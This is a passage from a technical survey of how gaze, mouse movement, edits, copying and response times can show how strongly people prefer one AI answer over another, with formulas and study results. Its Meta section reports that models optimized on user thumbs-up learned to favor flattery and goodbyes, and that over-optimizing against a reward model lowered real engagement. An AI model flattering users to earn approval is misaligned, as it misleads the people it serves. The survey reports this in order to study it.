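Looking at an option may also make people more likely to choose it. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* cites experiments in which people tended to choose the snack they had looked at longer, even when they had rated both snacks equally. It also cites evidence that looking itself influences choices.

The attentional drift-diffusion model explains this by giving less weight to whichever option a person isn't looking at. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, describe its drift as

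d(v_A − θ·v_B) while the person looks at A

d(θ·v_A − v_B) while the person looks at B

where v_A and v_B are the values of the options, d sets the speed, and θ is a number between 0 and 1. For example, let A be worth 5, B be worth 4, and θ be 0.3. With d = 1, the drift is 3.8 toward A while the person looks at A, and 2.5 toward B while they look at B. If they divide their time equally, the average drift is 0.65 toward A. If they spend 70% of the time looking at B, it is 0.61 toward B, although they value A more. In this model, an eye-catching layout could change which answer a rater chooses.

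Zylberberg and colleagues tested the model on data from several earlier experiments with snacks. The model predicts that when people choose the snack they rated lower, they will have spent especially long looking at it, since only extra attention could have made up for its lower value. The researchers found no such difference in any of the datasets.

They propose that people often decide first and then look at their choice while moving to press the key. In support of this, people became even more likely to look at the chosen snack just after the key press. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the length of a person's first look also predicted their choice in trials where they later looked elsewhere.

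### Whether the share measures strength

If people look at their choice for a while after deciding, the extra time may be about the same for weak and strong preferences. The chosen answer's share of the total viewing time would still differ. Suppose a rater always spends half a second longer on the chosen answer than on the other. The chosen answer then gets 62.5% of the time in a two-second comparison and 52.5% in a ten-second one. The share would appear to measure strength only because strong preferences lead to faster choices. A researcher should therefore check whether the share predicts anything that total time doesn't.

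The share of time raters spend viewing each option may be more useful after they have made a first choice. In an experiment in *Humans actively sample evidence to support prior beliefs*, people chose between two options, could view both again, and then made a final choice. The more confident they were in their first choice, the larger the share of time they spent viewing the option they had chosen. People who spent a larger share of time on that option were also less likely to change their minds. However, they could have been confirming what they already believed.

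With text, the share also depends on length. In PreferRead, the chosen answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130. If raters read every word at the same speed, the chosen answers would receive 52% of the reading time because of their length alone. A fairer measure would compare the actual share with the share expected from the number of words.

Dividing by length creates another problem, because people slow down when text is confusing. The 24 readers in the *OASST-ETC* study read answers one at a time and spent slightly longer per word on the rejected ones. The preferred answers were longer, so they could still have taken more time in total. The labels came from the original dataset, not the readers, so some readers may have preferred the other answer. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a long look at a phrase as approval. In one PreferRead comparison, for example, a rater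 lingered over an answer's strange claim that people use mayonnaise as a weapon.

### Switching and confidence

How often people switch between options may be a better guide to how sure they are than the share of time. After each choice, the participants in the image experiment rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Papadopoulos and colleagues then tried to tell high-confidence choices from the rest, using data from people on whom they hadn't trained the classifier:

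| Information used | Accuracy | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Number of switches between images | 66.1% | 0.70 |
| All gaze measures | 62.4% | 0.67 |
| Response time | 58.1% | 0.66 |
| Always guessing the more common category | 55.0% | – |

Switching was only slightly better than response time as measured by the area under the curve, which here is the chance of ranking a high-confidence choice above a less confident one. The larger gap in accuracy may partly reflect the classifier's cutoff between the categories.

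People switch more times when they take longer to choose, so the researchers also calculated switches per second. The rate was 0.38 for low confidence, 0.34 for medium and 0.31 for high. Over an 11-second choice, that is about 4.2 switches when confidence is low and 3.4 when it is high. The final shift toward the chosen image indicated which image people would pick, but it did not differ detectably with confidence.

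Sepulveda and colleagues also found that people were less confident when they switched their gaze between snacks more often. In PreferRead, looping was more common among raters who disagreed. All three results fit the idea that people switch more when they are unsure. But confidence is not the same as strength of preference. The image experiment also excluded obvious defects, so it offers little evidence about very strong preferences.

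How often raters switch between answers may indicate the strength of their preference less well when the answers are long. People can take in an image at a glance and compare it with another several times in ten seconds, but they may switch only once or twice while reading two pages of text.

### Predicting choices from a webcam and a mouse

Chang and colleagues tested gaze and mouse movement in a setting closer to ordinary chatbot use. Workers chose topics that interested them, asked questions and compared answers from two AI models. The text was not blurred, and the website recorded the estimated gaze position and the cursor position about ten times a second. The resulting dataset, IFLLM, has 695 comparisons.

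The researchers trained models to predict which answer a worker preferred. Then they used the predictions to train eight small language models with direct preference optimization. An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the answers from 1 to 10 before and after this training:

| Source of the preference labels | Accuracy in predicting choices | Average gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the answers | 55.5% | 0.12 |
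| Gaze without mouse | 60.9% | 0.11 |
| Mouse without gaze | 62.7% | 0.35 |
| Gaze and mouse | 64.2% | 0.19 |
| Workers' actual choices | – | 0.11 |

The improvement in accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers selected the 50 most useful measurements using all the data, including the comparisons they later tested the model on. Without this selection, accuracy was 60.7%, still about five percentage points above the text model. Some of the mouse measurements also covered the time workers spent recording their preferences, so the cursor's path to the buttons may have partly revealed their answers.

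Mouse movement was especially useful for long answers, because workers had to put the cursor over an answer to scroll through it. The cursor showed how far they had read, and they tended to read further into answers they liked. For short answers, which needed no scrolling, the model relied more on gaze. Mouse movement might therefore be much less informative on a website that shows both answers in full.

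The mouse model was less accurate than the combined model but improved the language models more. Chang and colleagues suggest that the combined model learned noise from the webcam data. Chance may also have contributed. The difference in accuracy is only about 10 of the 695 comparisons. The difference in gains is larger, at about two standard errors, but the mouse model was the best of several that the researchers tried.

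More surprisingly, training on predictions from mouse movements worked better than training on the workers' actual choices. If mouse movements only helped to guess the choice, the choice itself should have been at least as useful. The researchers attribute this to confidence. Each prediction came with a probability, and their training method gave more weight to confident predictions but weighted all actual choices equally.

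If this explanation is right, mouse movements may carry information about preference strength that the choices lack. But the researchers also used a different version of the training method when training on the actual choices. Predictions from the text, which also came with probabilities, produced a gain of only 0.12. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the mouse model's advantage came from preference strength, better training labels or chance.

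The use of an AI judge adds further uncertainty. People checked a sample of only 30 prompts for one language model. They preferred the combined model's results to the text model's, but they didn't check the mouse model, which had the largest gain.

### Gaze predicted from the text

Other researchers do not record raters at all. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which uses a separate model to predict how long people would look at each word. The reward model receives these predictions along with the text.

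On a test set of 416 pairs from OASST1, a public collection of chatbot conversations, this raised the accuracy of one reward model from 65.9% to 70.2%, or about 18 more correct pairs. On 364 pairs from HelpSteer2, accuracy rose from 54.7% to 62.3%, or about 28 more correct pairs. These are the best results from six versions of the method.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Psychophysical Attentional Distribution for Gaze-Augmented Reward Modeling*, extended GazeReward to account for the fact that people also see words near the one they are looking at. They spread each word's predicted reading time over its neighbors. The weight for a neighbor at distance n is proportional to

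e^(−n² / 2σ²)

where σ can differ between the left and the right. In the best version for OASST1, σ averaged 0.80 on the left and 3.47 on the right. A position four places to the right then gets about half as much weight as the original position, while one two places to the left gets about 4%. English readers also take in more text to the right of where they look.

This raised accuracy on OASST1 from 69.2% to 74.8%, with GazeReward rather than a text-only model as the baseline. Accuracy also rose from 59.5% to 62.6% on HelpSteer2 and from 65.7% to 74.2% on UltraFeedback. But using the same σ on both sides gave 74.2% on OASST1, almost as good as the more humanlike version, so much of the benefit may come from smoothing noisy predictions rather than from imitating human vision.

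Predicted gaze can't measure how strongly a particular rater holds a preference, because it depends only on the text and is the same whether the rater chooses instantly or deliberates for five minutes. It may still help a reward model identify which words matter, particularly when the model is trained on only a few thousand pairs.

The accuracy figures for GazeReward, its extension and IFLLM measure direction, because they count how often a model picks the preferred answer. The switching results measure confidence, and PreferRead measures agreement. None of these studies of AI outputs compared gaze or mouse movement with a separate measure of preference strength. IFLLM's workers also rated each answer from 1 to 5, so a first test could check whether they switch less between answers with very different ratings, though Chang and colleagues report that workers rarely varied their scores within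 a session.

### Consent and privacy

A website needs permission to turn on a camera but can usually record mouse movements without permission. Chang and colleagues warn that their results could encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without consent. A record of what someone lingers on can reveal interests or worries they never mention, such as concern about a particular disease.

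Papadopoulos and colleagues note that companies could secretly infer people's preferences from their gaze to manipulate them, and argue that such uses would require explicit consent and clear disclosure. Their participants agreed to be recorded, as did those in PreferRead and IFLLM, and IFLLM's website didn't save any video. Removing names may not be enough to keep participants anonymous, since de Langis and colleagues note that mouse movements, like other behavioral data, could identify them.

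Paid raters may find it hard to refuse recording if their work depends on accepting it. The data can also affect how a company treats them. de Langis and colleagues suggest flagging unusually fast reading as possible low-quality work, which could catch careless raters but also penalize careful ones who read quickly. Consent to help train a model should not automatically cover this kind of monitoring.

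As with response times, raters who know how a company uses the recordings can exaggerate their preferences, for example by leaving the cursor on answers they want to promote. Results from raters who didn't know may therefore not hold once the company has told them.

Companies can reduce the privacy risk by keeping only a few totals per comparison, such as the time spent on each answer and the number of switches, and deleting the detailed recording. Predicted gaze avoids recording raters, which is why Lopez-Cardona and colleagues see no privacy concerns in GazeReward. The models that predict gaze were still trained on recordings of real readers, but this requires recording far fewer people.

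## Edits, changed answers and other user actions

Gaze and mouse records mostly cover what a rater does before choosing. Raters may also change their choice before they submit it, or choose differently when they see the same pair again. People who use chatbots for their own work leave other evidence, for example when they rewrite a response, copy it or give it a thumbs-up.

### Evidence that arrives after a choice

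In the basic drift-diffusion model (DDM), a decision is final once the evidence reaches a boundary. *Changes of mind in decision-making* (Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to allow changes of mind. Three people judged whether a field of noisy dots was moving left or right, and answered by moving a handle to a target on that side. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved, but on some trials the hand started toward one target and then curved to the other. Most of these changes corrected a mistake.

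The researchers explain these switches by non-decision time, which they estimated at 300 to 400 milliseconds. Because of this delay, the last dots a person saw came too late to affect the first choice. In their model, this late evidence keeps adding to the total, and the person switches if the total reaches a second boundary on the opposite side before a deadline. The dot displays supported this account. On trials where people switched, random fluctuations early in the display had favored the first choice only weakly, and those just before the movement tended to favor the final choice.

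van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, had four people report their choice and confidence with one movement. They revised one or both in 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, and changed their confidence more often than their choice. Continued accumulation explained both kinds of revision.

Answers stay on the screen, so raters can keep reading and gather more than a fraction of a second of late evidence. *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* describes a task closer to rating, in which the display remained visible and patients had no time pressure. They changed direction in about 10% of trials, and a model in which evidence continued to accumulate predicted when they did. But new evidence may not be necessary for a change of mind. In *Changes-of-mind in the absence of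 new post-decision evidence*, Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020) found that people also switched without new evidence, mostly after slow first responses, and suggest that a different mechanism is responsible.

### Reversals and preference strength

The extended model can show how much a reversal reveals. Suppose a rater has a boundary of 1, evidence keeps arriving for one unit of time after the first choice, and the rater switches if the total reaches 0.5 on the other side:

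| Preference strength | Chance of a reversal | Chance if the first choice was the less preferred answer | Reversals that end on the preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 18% | 55% |
| 1 | 7% | 43% | 73% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 79% | 88% |

Raters are about eight times as likely to reverse a choice at a preference strength of 0.2 as at 2, so a reversal is good evidence of a weak preference. Keeping a choice is only slight evidence of a strong preference, since raters also keep 87% of their choices at 0.2. In all three rows, most reversals end on the answer the rater prefers, so a company should train on the final choice.

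The third column is a reason for caution, because a strong preference makes raters more likely to switch if they first pick the answer they like less. For example, a rater might click on a well-written answer, notice that it recommends a lethal dose, and change to the other one. Such mistaken first choices are rare in the model, because a strong preference usually determines the first choice too. They may be more common with long texts, since raters can choose before they reach the important sentence. A company could ask raters how strong their preference is each time they switch, which would add few questions.

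How often people reverse a choice also depends on how cautiously they respond. Two participants in the study by Resulaj and colleagues made fewer initial mistakes and changed their minds less often when told to respond more slowly. A rater who reverses often could therefore be impatient but have preferences as strong as other raters'.

### Choosing again later

A company can also show raters the same pair again on another day, as in the three-day retest of "slightly better" and "much better" ratings. In *Explicit representation of confidence informs future value-based decisions*, Folke, Jacobsen and colleagues (2017) found that low confidence predicted changed choices, especially among people whose confidence reports were more accurate. Low confidence also predicted changed choices in De Martino's snack experiment.

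However, the first choice can affect the second. Lee and Daunizeau (2020), in *Choosing what we like vs liking what we choose*, discuss a long-known effect: people value an item more after choosing it and less after rejecting it. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, found that repetition made people's choices between gambles more consistent with each other but not with expected value. If the same happens with AI answers, showing raters the same pair many times would make their preference look stronger than it was at first.

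Confidence can make people stick with a choice too. In an experiment in *Confidence drives a neural confirmation bias*, researchers raised 28 people's confidence without detectably changing their accuracy or speed. People whose confidence rose more tended to have a larger drop in changes of mind, with a correlation of −0.69.

People may vary their answers on purpose. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants the same questions several times in a row and told them the questions would repeat. A large majority still gave different answers to the same question, which the researchers attribute to deliberate randomization. If raters do this too, a 70–30 split would still suggest that neither answer is far better, but the Bradley–Terry formula would no longer correctly estimate the difference between them.

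### Three ways to learn from an edit

Chatbot users who edit an answer produce a second version and show which one they would rather use. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (Gao, Taymanov and colleagues, 2024) aimed to reduce how much users edit a writing assistant's answers. It measured the edits by edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions of tokens (words or parts of words) that turns the original into the edited text.

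One method learns from users' edits without retraining the language model. After a substantial edit, the model writes a short description of the preference that might explain it, such as "bullet points, brief". When a similar task comes up, the assistant adds the description to its instructions. In tests on summaries and emails, with GPT-4 simulating the user, this led to less editing than the alternatives the researchers tried. The descriptions don't record how strongly a user holds each preference.

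Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study how to retrain the model on a log of edits. Each entry contains a prompt x, the model's answer y and the user's version y′. A company can use it in three ways:

- **Imitation:** train the model to produce y′ when it sees x.
- **Preference:** treat y′ as the chosen answer and y as the rejected one, then use direct preference optimization (DPO).
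- **Cost:** train a second model to predict the edit distance from x and y, then train the language model to produce answers with a low predicted cost.

Training a model to imitate users' edited answers works well if users turn a poor answer into an ideal one. If they fix only the worst faults, the model learns to copy the faults that remain. Preference training requires only that the edited answer be better than the original.

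To justify preference training, Misra and colleagues assume that edits follow a balance equation:

q(y′ | x, y) / q(y | x, y′) = π\*(y′ | x) / π\*(y | x)

Here q(y′ | x, y) is the probability that a user changes y into y′, and π\* is the ideal language model, which favors answers that need little editing but stays close to the original model. If π\* would produce y′ three times as often as y, users must be three times as likely to change y into y′ as to change y′ into y.

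With one scaling constant set to 1, this leads to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y′ preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(c(y) − c(y′))))

where c is the average amount of editing that an answer would need. In this theory, preference strength is the editing that the better version saves.

The balance equation is hard to believe for small corrections. Suppose a user always adds a missing comma and never removes a correct one. The ratio on the left is then infinite, so the equation implies that the ideal model never omits the comma, however little the user cares. Choices between answers that differ by one spelling error raise the same problem.

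The theory also assumes that users have at least some chance, γ, of reaching the ideal answer in one edit. Each round of editing then reduces the distance between the model's answers and the ideal ones by at least a fraction γ. After one round, at most 20% of the distance remains if γ = 0.8, but up to 90% may remain if γ = 0.1. A model trained to imitate the edited answers keeps this error even with more data. Preference training avoids the error but requires a log that covers the relevant kinds of answers well.

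Misra and colleagues tested this with two simulated users who had the same preferences. The strong user corrected everything that didn't fit them, while the weak user corrected only a random selection each time. The researchers trained models on each user's edits and then measured how much the strong user changed their answers. The table gives the edit distance divided by the length of the answer, so lower is better:

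| Training method | Summaries, strong user's edits | Summaries, weak user's edits | Emails, strong user's edits | Emails, weak user's edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Imitation | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preference (DPO) | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Imitation and preference together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

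As the theory predicts, imitation worked much better with the strong user's edits, at least for summaries. In the email task, preference training depended less on who made the edits, but it made summaries worse than no training when the edits came from the strong user. Combining the two methods worked far better for summaries but no better than preference training alone for emails. The last method tries each trained model on real requests and increasingly uses the one whose output needs the least editing, which avoids the worst results. The researchers didn't test the cost method, because it was hard to implement.

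### Long edits and strong dislike

The size of an edit may not show how strongly a user wants the change. For example, a doctor using an AI model to draft a note for a patient might change "take 50 mg" to "take 5 mg", then replace 45 words in another paragraph to make its tone warmer. The edit distance, measured in words, is 1 for the dose and 45 for the tone. If the doctor had time for only one edit, they would correct the dose, but a model trained to minimize edit distance would learn to fix the tone first.

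If people edit only when the improvement is worth the effort, the effort an edit takes sets a minimum on how strong their preference is, but no maximum. Someone who spends five minutes rewriting a paragraph presumably thinks the improvement is worth at least five minutes of work. Correcting a drug dose takes two seconds, but the person may still care about it a great deal. A slow edit is therefore better evidence of a strong preference than a quick edit is of a weak one.

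Edit distance is also an imperfect measure of effort. A user can have another AI model rewrite the whole page with one click, or spend an hour checking a figure before changing one digit. A user who finds a draft hopeless may discard it and start again. If the log records the discarded draft as unedited, the worst answer gets an edit distance of zero.

The weak and strong simulated users wanted the same things, but the weak user made fewer corrections, so a company that measured preference strength by edit distance would wrongly conclude that the weak user cared less. As with response time, comparisons within one person are safer than comparisons between people. Within-person comparisons still need testing on real users, because a simulated user with a written list of preferences doesn't care about some more than others unless the list includes strengths.

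### Copied answers and silence

Most users neither edit an answer nor rate it. Some copy it, which suggests that they found it useful, but many people who like an answer simply read it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, represent this as

Y = Y\* × T

Y is 1 if the user copies the answer, Y\* is 1 if they like it, and T is 1 if they would copy it if they liked it. A copy requires both Y\* and T to be 1. If the user doesn't copy the answer, they may dislike it, they may be someone who wouldn't copy it even if they liked it, or both.

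The chance of acting varies with the task. People often copy a good answer to a factual question but rarely copy a good reply in a casual chat. If p is the chance that a user likes an answer and t the chance that they would act, then

P(liked, given no copy) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose users like 60% of answers in both factual questions and casual chat, and copy only answers they like. If t, the share of liked answers they copy, is 0.8 for factual questions, an uncopied answer has a 23% chance of being one the user liked. If t is 0.1 for casual chat, the chance is 57%. A reward model that treated every uncopied answer as a failure would learn that users dislike casual conversation.

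The correction, called ImplicitRM, trains one small network to estimate p and another to estimate t, both from the text. It counts each copied answer as liked and uses the formula to split each uncopied answer between liked and disliked, so the uncopied casual reply would count as 57% liked and 43% disliked. Training alternates between calculating these shares and updating the networks.

Wang and colleagues prove that this gives an unbiased training objective if the estimated shares are correct. But the copying rate gives only the product of p and t. If users copy 6% of a certain kind of answer, they might like 60% and copy 10% of those, or like 10% and copy 60% of those. Both possibilities fit the copying data equally well, so a company would need other information, such as a few direct ratings, to tell which is right.

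The researchers tested the method on three datasets with known ratings, which they reduced to liked or disliked. They simulated the copying, with a chance of action that depended on the true label. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained:

| Dataset | Every uncopied answer counts as disliked | Best competing method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---|---|---|
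| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Existing methods achieved most of the same improvement over the simple approach, and one of them had a lower average absolute error on two of the three datasets. Both parts of the correction helped on HelpSteer, where R² fell to 0.24 when the model didn't account for liked answers that nobody copied, and to 0.22 when it didn't learn how the chance of action varied.

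The method assumes that a copy always means approval, but people also copy by accident, or copy a bad answer to show a colleague, so real data could be noisier than the simulation. The method estimates whether a user likes an answer, not how much. If people mostly copy answers they feel strongly about, some of the variation in t reflects preference strength, and the correction would remove that information.

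### User signals at Meta

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used such signals to improve AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta trained models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes, react with a heart, thumbs-up or thumbs-down, or write feedback. The researchers regarded a heart as strong approval, which would make hearts and thumbs-up a simple scale of strength, but they used only the predictions of thumbs-up and continuing because these performed most reliably.

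In a small study, these two predictions largely agreed with a reward model trained on comparisons by paid raters. The researchers nevertheless decided not to use them as direct rewards in reinforcement learning, where the language model repeatedly adjusts its answers to raise its score. They found four problems:

- Users often ignored a helpful clarifying question and gave a thumbs-up to the final answer, so the model learned to prefer long answers to questions.
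- Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, which made the model favor flattery and goodbyes.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the model could predict reactions from the activity without judging the answer.
- The model paid too much attention to how happy the user had seemed earlier and too little to the latest answer.

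These biases matter more in reinforcement learning because the language model can learn to exaggerate whatever earns a high score. Meta instead used the predictions as additional scores in rejection sampling, where a model writes several answers to each prompt and the company trains on the best-scoring one if its score is high enough. Biased scores can still lead Meta to choose the wrong answer, but only from those the model has already written.

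Meta's twelfth version illustrates the risk of optimizing too hard, even with a reward model trained on preferences. On prompts from real users, the reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, but in only 43.7% on internal test conversations. In a week-long test with users, the number of people engaging barely changed and the depth of their engagement fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now aim to keep a new version's win rate on the reward model below 65%.

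Seven of the eight versions that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement. The versions also differed in training data, methods and features, so these tests don't isolate the effect of user signals. Engagement is a doubtful measure of preference, since a user may send another message because they enjoyed the answer or because it didn't help.

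## Estimating a reward model from choices and response times

If the drift-diffusion model (DDM) is right, dividing a rater's average signed choice between two answers by their mean decision time gives the strength of their preference. To use this ratio directly, a company would need many judgments of every pair. But a reward model usually learns from pairs that raters have judged only once, and then has to score answers that nobody has judged. Researchers have developed several ways to train reward models on both choices and response times.

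### Repeated judgments and linear rewards

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* introduced the approach in 2024 for a system that asks one person a series of questions and has limited time to find the option they like best. The method assumes that utility is linear, meaning a weighted sum of an option's known features, such as a meal's price, sweetness and size. The weights are the same for every option, so each comparison helps to predict the others.

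The inputs are the features of each pair, the person's choices and their decision times. The method has three steps:

1. For each pair, average the signed choices and average the decision times.
2. Divide the average choice by the average time.
3. Use linear regression to find the weights that best predict these ratios from the differences in features, counting each pair in proportion to how often the person judged it.

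The output is the person's weights divided by their boundary. That is enough to order the options, because dividing every weight by the same positive number doesn't change how the options rank.

The method averages the choices and the response times for each pair, then divides the average choice by the average time. Dividing each choice by its own time before averaging would overstate the strength of the preference, because a few very fast decisions would produce huge ratios. With a boundary of 1, a true strength of 1 would come out as about 1.7 and a true strength of 4 as about 5. Because it averages first, the method needs several judgments of each pair.

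The researchers compared their method with logistic regression on the choices alone, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry model with linear rewards. In a simulation with ten options and 50 questions, the choice-only method became better at finding the best option as preferences grew stronger, but then became worse as they grew stronger still, because the choices became less informative. The researchers' method, which also used decision times, did better, particularly when preferences were strong.

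Another solution is to ask mostly about close pairs, where choices are informative. But the system doesn't know in advance which pairs are close, and people take longer to answer those questions. When the researchers limited the total time, this strategy did worse than choosing questions without regard to closeness.

For these time-limited tests, the researchers fitted a DDM to each participant in three datasets of real choices, including choices between snacks and between gambles with food as the prize, and then simulated new answers from the fitted models. Adding decision times made the system less likely to recommend the wrong option in all three datasets. The simulated people had realistic preferences and caution, but they followed the DDM exactly, so the tests don't show how well the method works when people depart from it.

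### Learning from one judgment per pair

Sawarni and colleagues' method can train a neural network on ordinary comparisons, each with one choice and one decision time. It doesn't require repeated judgments, control over the questions or linear rewards.

Let r(X) be the reward difference for a pair X, and let Y be +1 if the rater picks the first answer and −1 if they pick the second. With a boundary of 1, the average of Y equals r(X) times the mean decision time. The obvious approach is to train a model t(X) to predict the mean decision time and then find the r that minimizes the average of

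(Y − r(X)·t(X))²

Sawarni and colleagues call this the naive loss because any error in the predicted time directly causes an error in the estimated reward. Suppose the true strength is 2, so the average choice is 0.964 and the mean time is 0.482. If the predicted time t(X) is 20% too high, the loss is lowest at r = 1.67. Such errors are likely, since the mean time is a nonlinear function of the reward even when the reward is linear.

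Their solution is the orthogonal loss:

(Y − (T − t(X))·r0(X) − r(X)·t(X))²

Here T is the recorded decision time and r0(X) is a rough first estimate of the reward difference. Training takes three steps:

1. Train r0 on the choices alone, as for an ordinary reward model.
2. Train t to predict the recorded times, or calculate it from r0 as tanh(r0)/r0.
3. Keep r0 and t fixed, and train r to minimize the average orthogonal loss.

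The output is r, the final reward model. Suppose r0 is 2 and the predicted time is 0.48. If the rater picks the first answer after 0.25 units of time, the loss for that judgment is lowest at r = 3.0. If they pick it after 1 unit, it is lowest at about −0.1. Fitting the final model to many judgments averages out this noise.

To see why the errors cancel, let r\* be the true strength for a pair and T\* the true mean time. Over many judgments, the loss is lowest at

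r = r\* + (r\* − r0)·(T\* − t)/t

The remaining error is the error in the first reward estimate multiplied by the relative error in the predicted time, so it is zero if either of them is zero. Statisticians call this property Neyman orthogonality. In the earlier example, suppose r0 is 1.6 instead of 2 and t is again 20% too high. The result is 1.93, only about 3% too low.

The product is small only if both errors are small. Suppose the true strength is 4 and the researcher calculates t from r0. If r0 is 3, the orthogonal loss gives 3.75, which is much closer. If r0 is 6, it gives about 3.0, replacing a large overestimate with a smaller underestimate. Rewards learned from choices alone are least reliable for strong preferences, where the correction matters most. Training t on the recorded times may be safer for those preferences, since Sawarni and colleagues show that an accurate t can make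 up for a poor r0.

The paper also gets tighter error bounds by training r0 and t on one half of the data and r on the other, so that the final model can't reuse the same noise. Some of its proofs cap very long decision times, because a single one could otherwise dominate the loss.

### How many comparisons strong preferences need

With choices alone, a researcher can only learn how strong a preference is from the rare occasions when the rater picks the other answer. The probability of this falls exponentially with the strength of the preference, so the variance of the estimate grows exponentially. For n judgments of one pair with a boundary of 1, the formulas from Sawarni and colleagues give

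variance with choices alone = cosh²(r) / n

variance with the orthogonal loss = r / (n·tanh(r))

For large r, cosh²(r) is close to e^(2r)/4, while r/tanh(r) is close to r. The table uses these formulas to estimate how many judgments a researcher would need for a standard error of 10% of the true strength:

| Preference strength r | Choices alone | Choices and decision times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2,600 | 2,530 |
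| 1 | 240 | 130 |
| 2 | 350 | 52 |
| 4 | 4,700 | 25 |

These figures assume large samples and first-stage estimates accurate enough for their errors to cancel. The saving at a strength of 4 is very large, but a preference that strong is extreme, since it corresponds to a Bradley–Terry score gap of 8. At a strength of 2, decision times still cut the number of judgments needed by a factor of about seven.

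The exponential difference applies to a single pair or to data in which almost every pair is lopsided. With linear rewards, a choice-only model can learn the weights from close pairs and apply them to the others. If a dataset has plenty of close pairs, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows roughly with the cube of the size of the rewards. With decision times, the variance grows roughly in proportion to that size, so they still help, but much less than the last row of the table suggests.

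### Simulated judgments of images

Sawarni and colleagues tested their method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 images that AI models generated from text prompts. They used PickScore, an existing model that scores such images, as the true reward. They then simulated choices and response times from a DDM whose drift was the difference in PickScore between the two images. The test used real images and prompts but no human judgments or response times.

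The reward model was a small neural network that received each image and prompt as lists of 1,024 numbers produced by another AI model. The researchers trained it three times at each dataset size and tested it on 10,000 new pairs. Training with the orthogonal loss gave lower mean squared error and lower regret than training on choices alone or with the naive loss. Regret is the reward lost by picking the worse image.

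In another simulation, the true rewards came from randomly generated neural networks, and the training data had 2,000 pairs. The researchers tried 11 boundaries without telling the reward model which one they had used. The table gives the mean squared error for three of them:

| Boundary | Choices alone | Naive loss | Orthogonal loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13.1 | 10.3 | 9.3 |
| 1.5 | 18.4 | 12.3 | 9.8 |
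| 2.5 | 20.2 | 13.2 | 10.1 |

Regret improved much less than mean squared error. At a boundary of 2.5, the orthogonal loss halved the mean squared error compared with choices alone but reduced regret by only 18%, from 0.376 to 0.309. The naive loss had a regret of 0.317, and at two of the 11 boundaries its regret was slightly lower than the orthogonal loss's. The smaller improvement in regret makes sense because picking the better option requires only the direction of the preference. Response times help more when a company also needs to know how strong the preference is.

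### A loss that needs no predicted time

Echenique and colleagues avoid the first stage altogether. With a boundary of 1, they minimize the average of

½·T·r(X)² − Y·r(X)

For one judgment, the loss is lowest at r = Y/T. For several judgments of the same pair, it is lowest at the sum of the signed choices divided by the total time. If a rater picks the first answer twice, after 0.25 and 1 units of time, the estimate is 2/1.25 = 1.6. Averaging the separate ratios of 4 and 1 would give 2.5. Minimizing the loss therefore amounts to averaging the choices and the times before dividing, as the 2024 method does, but it doesn't require repeated judgments because a reward model can combine information from similar pairs.

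Researchers usually fit statistical models using the likelihood of the data. In a talk on their method, Sawarni and colleagues describe the likelihood of the response times as intractable because it contains an infinite series. Echenique and colleagues show that in the basic DDM, researchers can ignore the series when finding the most likely r. The joint probability of a choice and its time is the product of a simple term that depends on r and an infinite series that doesn't. The simple term gives the loss above.

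The simpler loss also appears to be at least as precise. If the DDM is correct, then for linear rewards and large samples its variance is never higher than the orthogonal loss's, because maximum likelihood weights each comparison optimally. Neither paper tests the two losses against each other, so it is unclear whether the orthogonal loss performs enough better with large neural networks to justify its extra stage.

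Echenique and colleagues prove that with linear rewards, the expected squared error in the estimated drift falls at least in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Doubling the data halves the bound on this error. The proof covers a simple algorithm that goes through the comparisons once, updates the weights after each one and averages all the weights along the way. It requires the following conditions:

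- The DDM is correct, and its drift is a linear function of the features.
- The boundary is constant and known. If it is unknown, the method estimates the weights divided by the boundary.
- The pairs are independent draws from one distribution, and their features are bounded.

The bound also increases with the number of features and the size of the weights. Suppose there are ten features, the boundary is 1, the largest possible difference in features has length 1, and the true weights have length 4. If the algorithm starts from zero, the bound on the mean squared error is about 0.14 after 10,000 comparisons. The bound doesn't get looser if some combinations of features hardly vary, which is useful because the features of AI answers often overlap.

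The theory is weaker for more complex reward functions. Echenique and colleagues bound how much worse a trained model can do on new pairs than on its training data. For a simple nonlinear model, the bound shrinks in proportion to log(n)/√n, which is much slower than 1/n. Training may also stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

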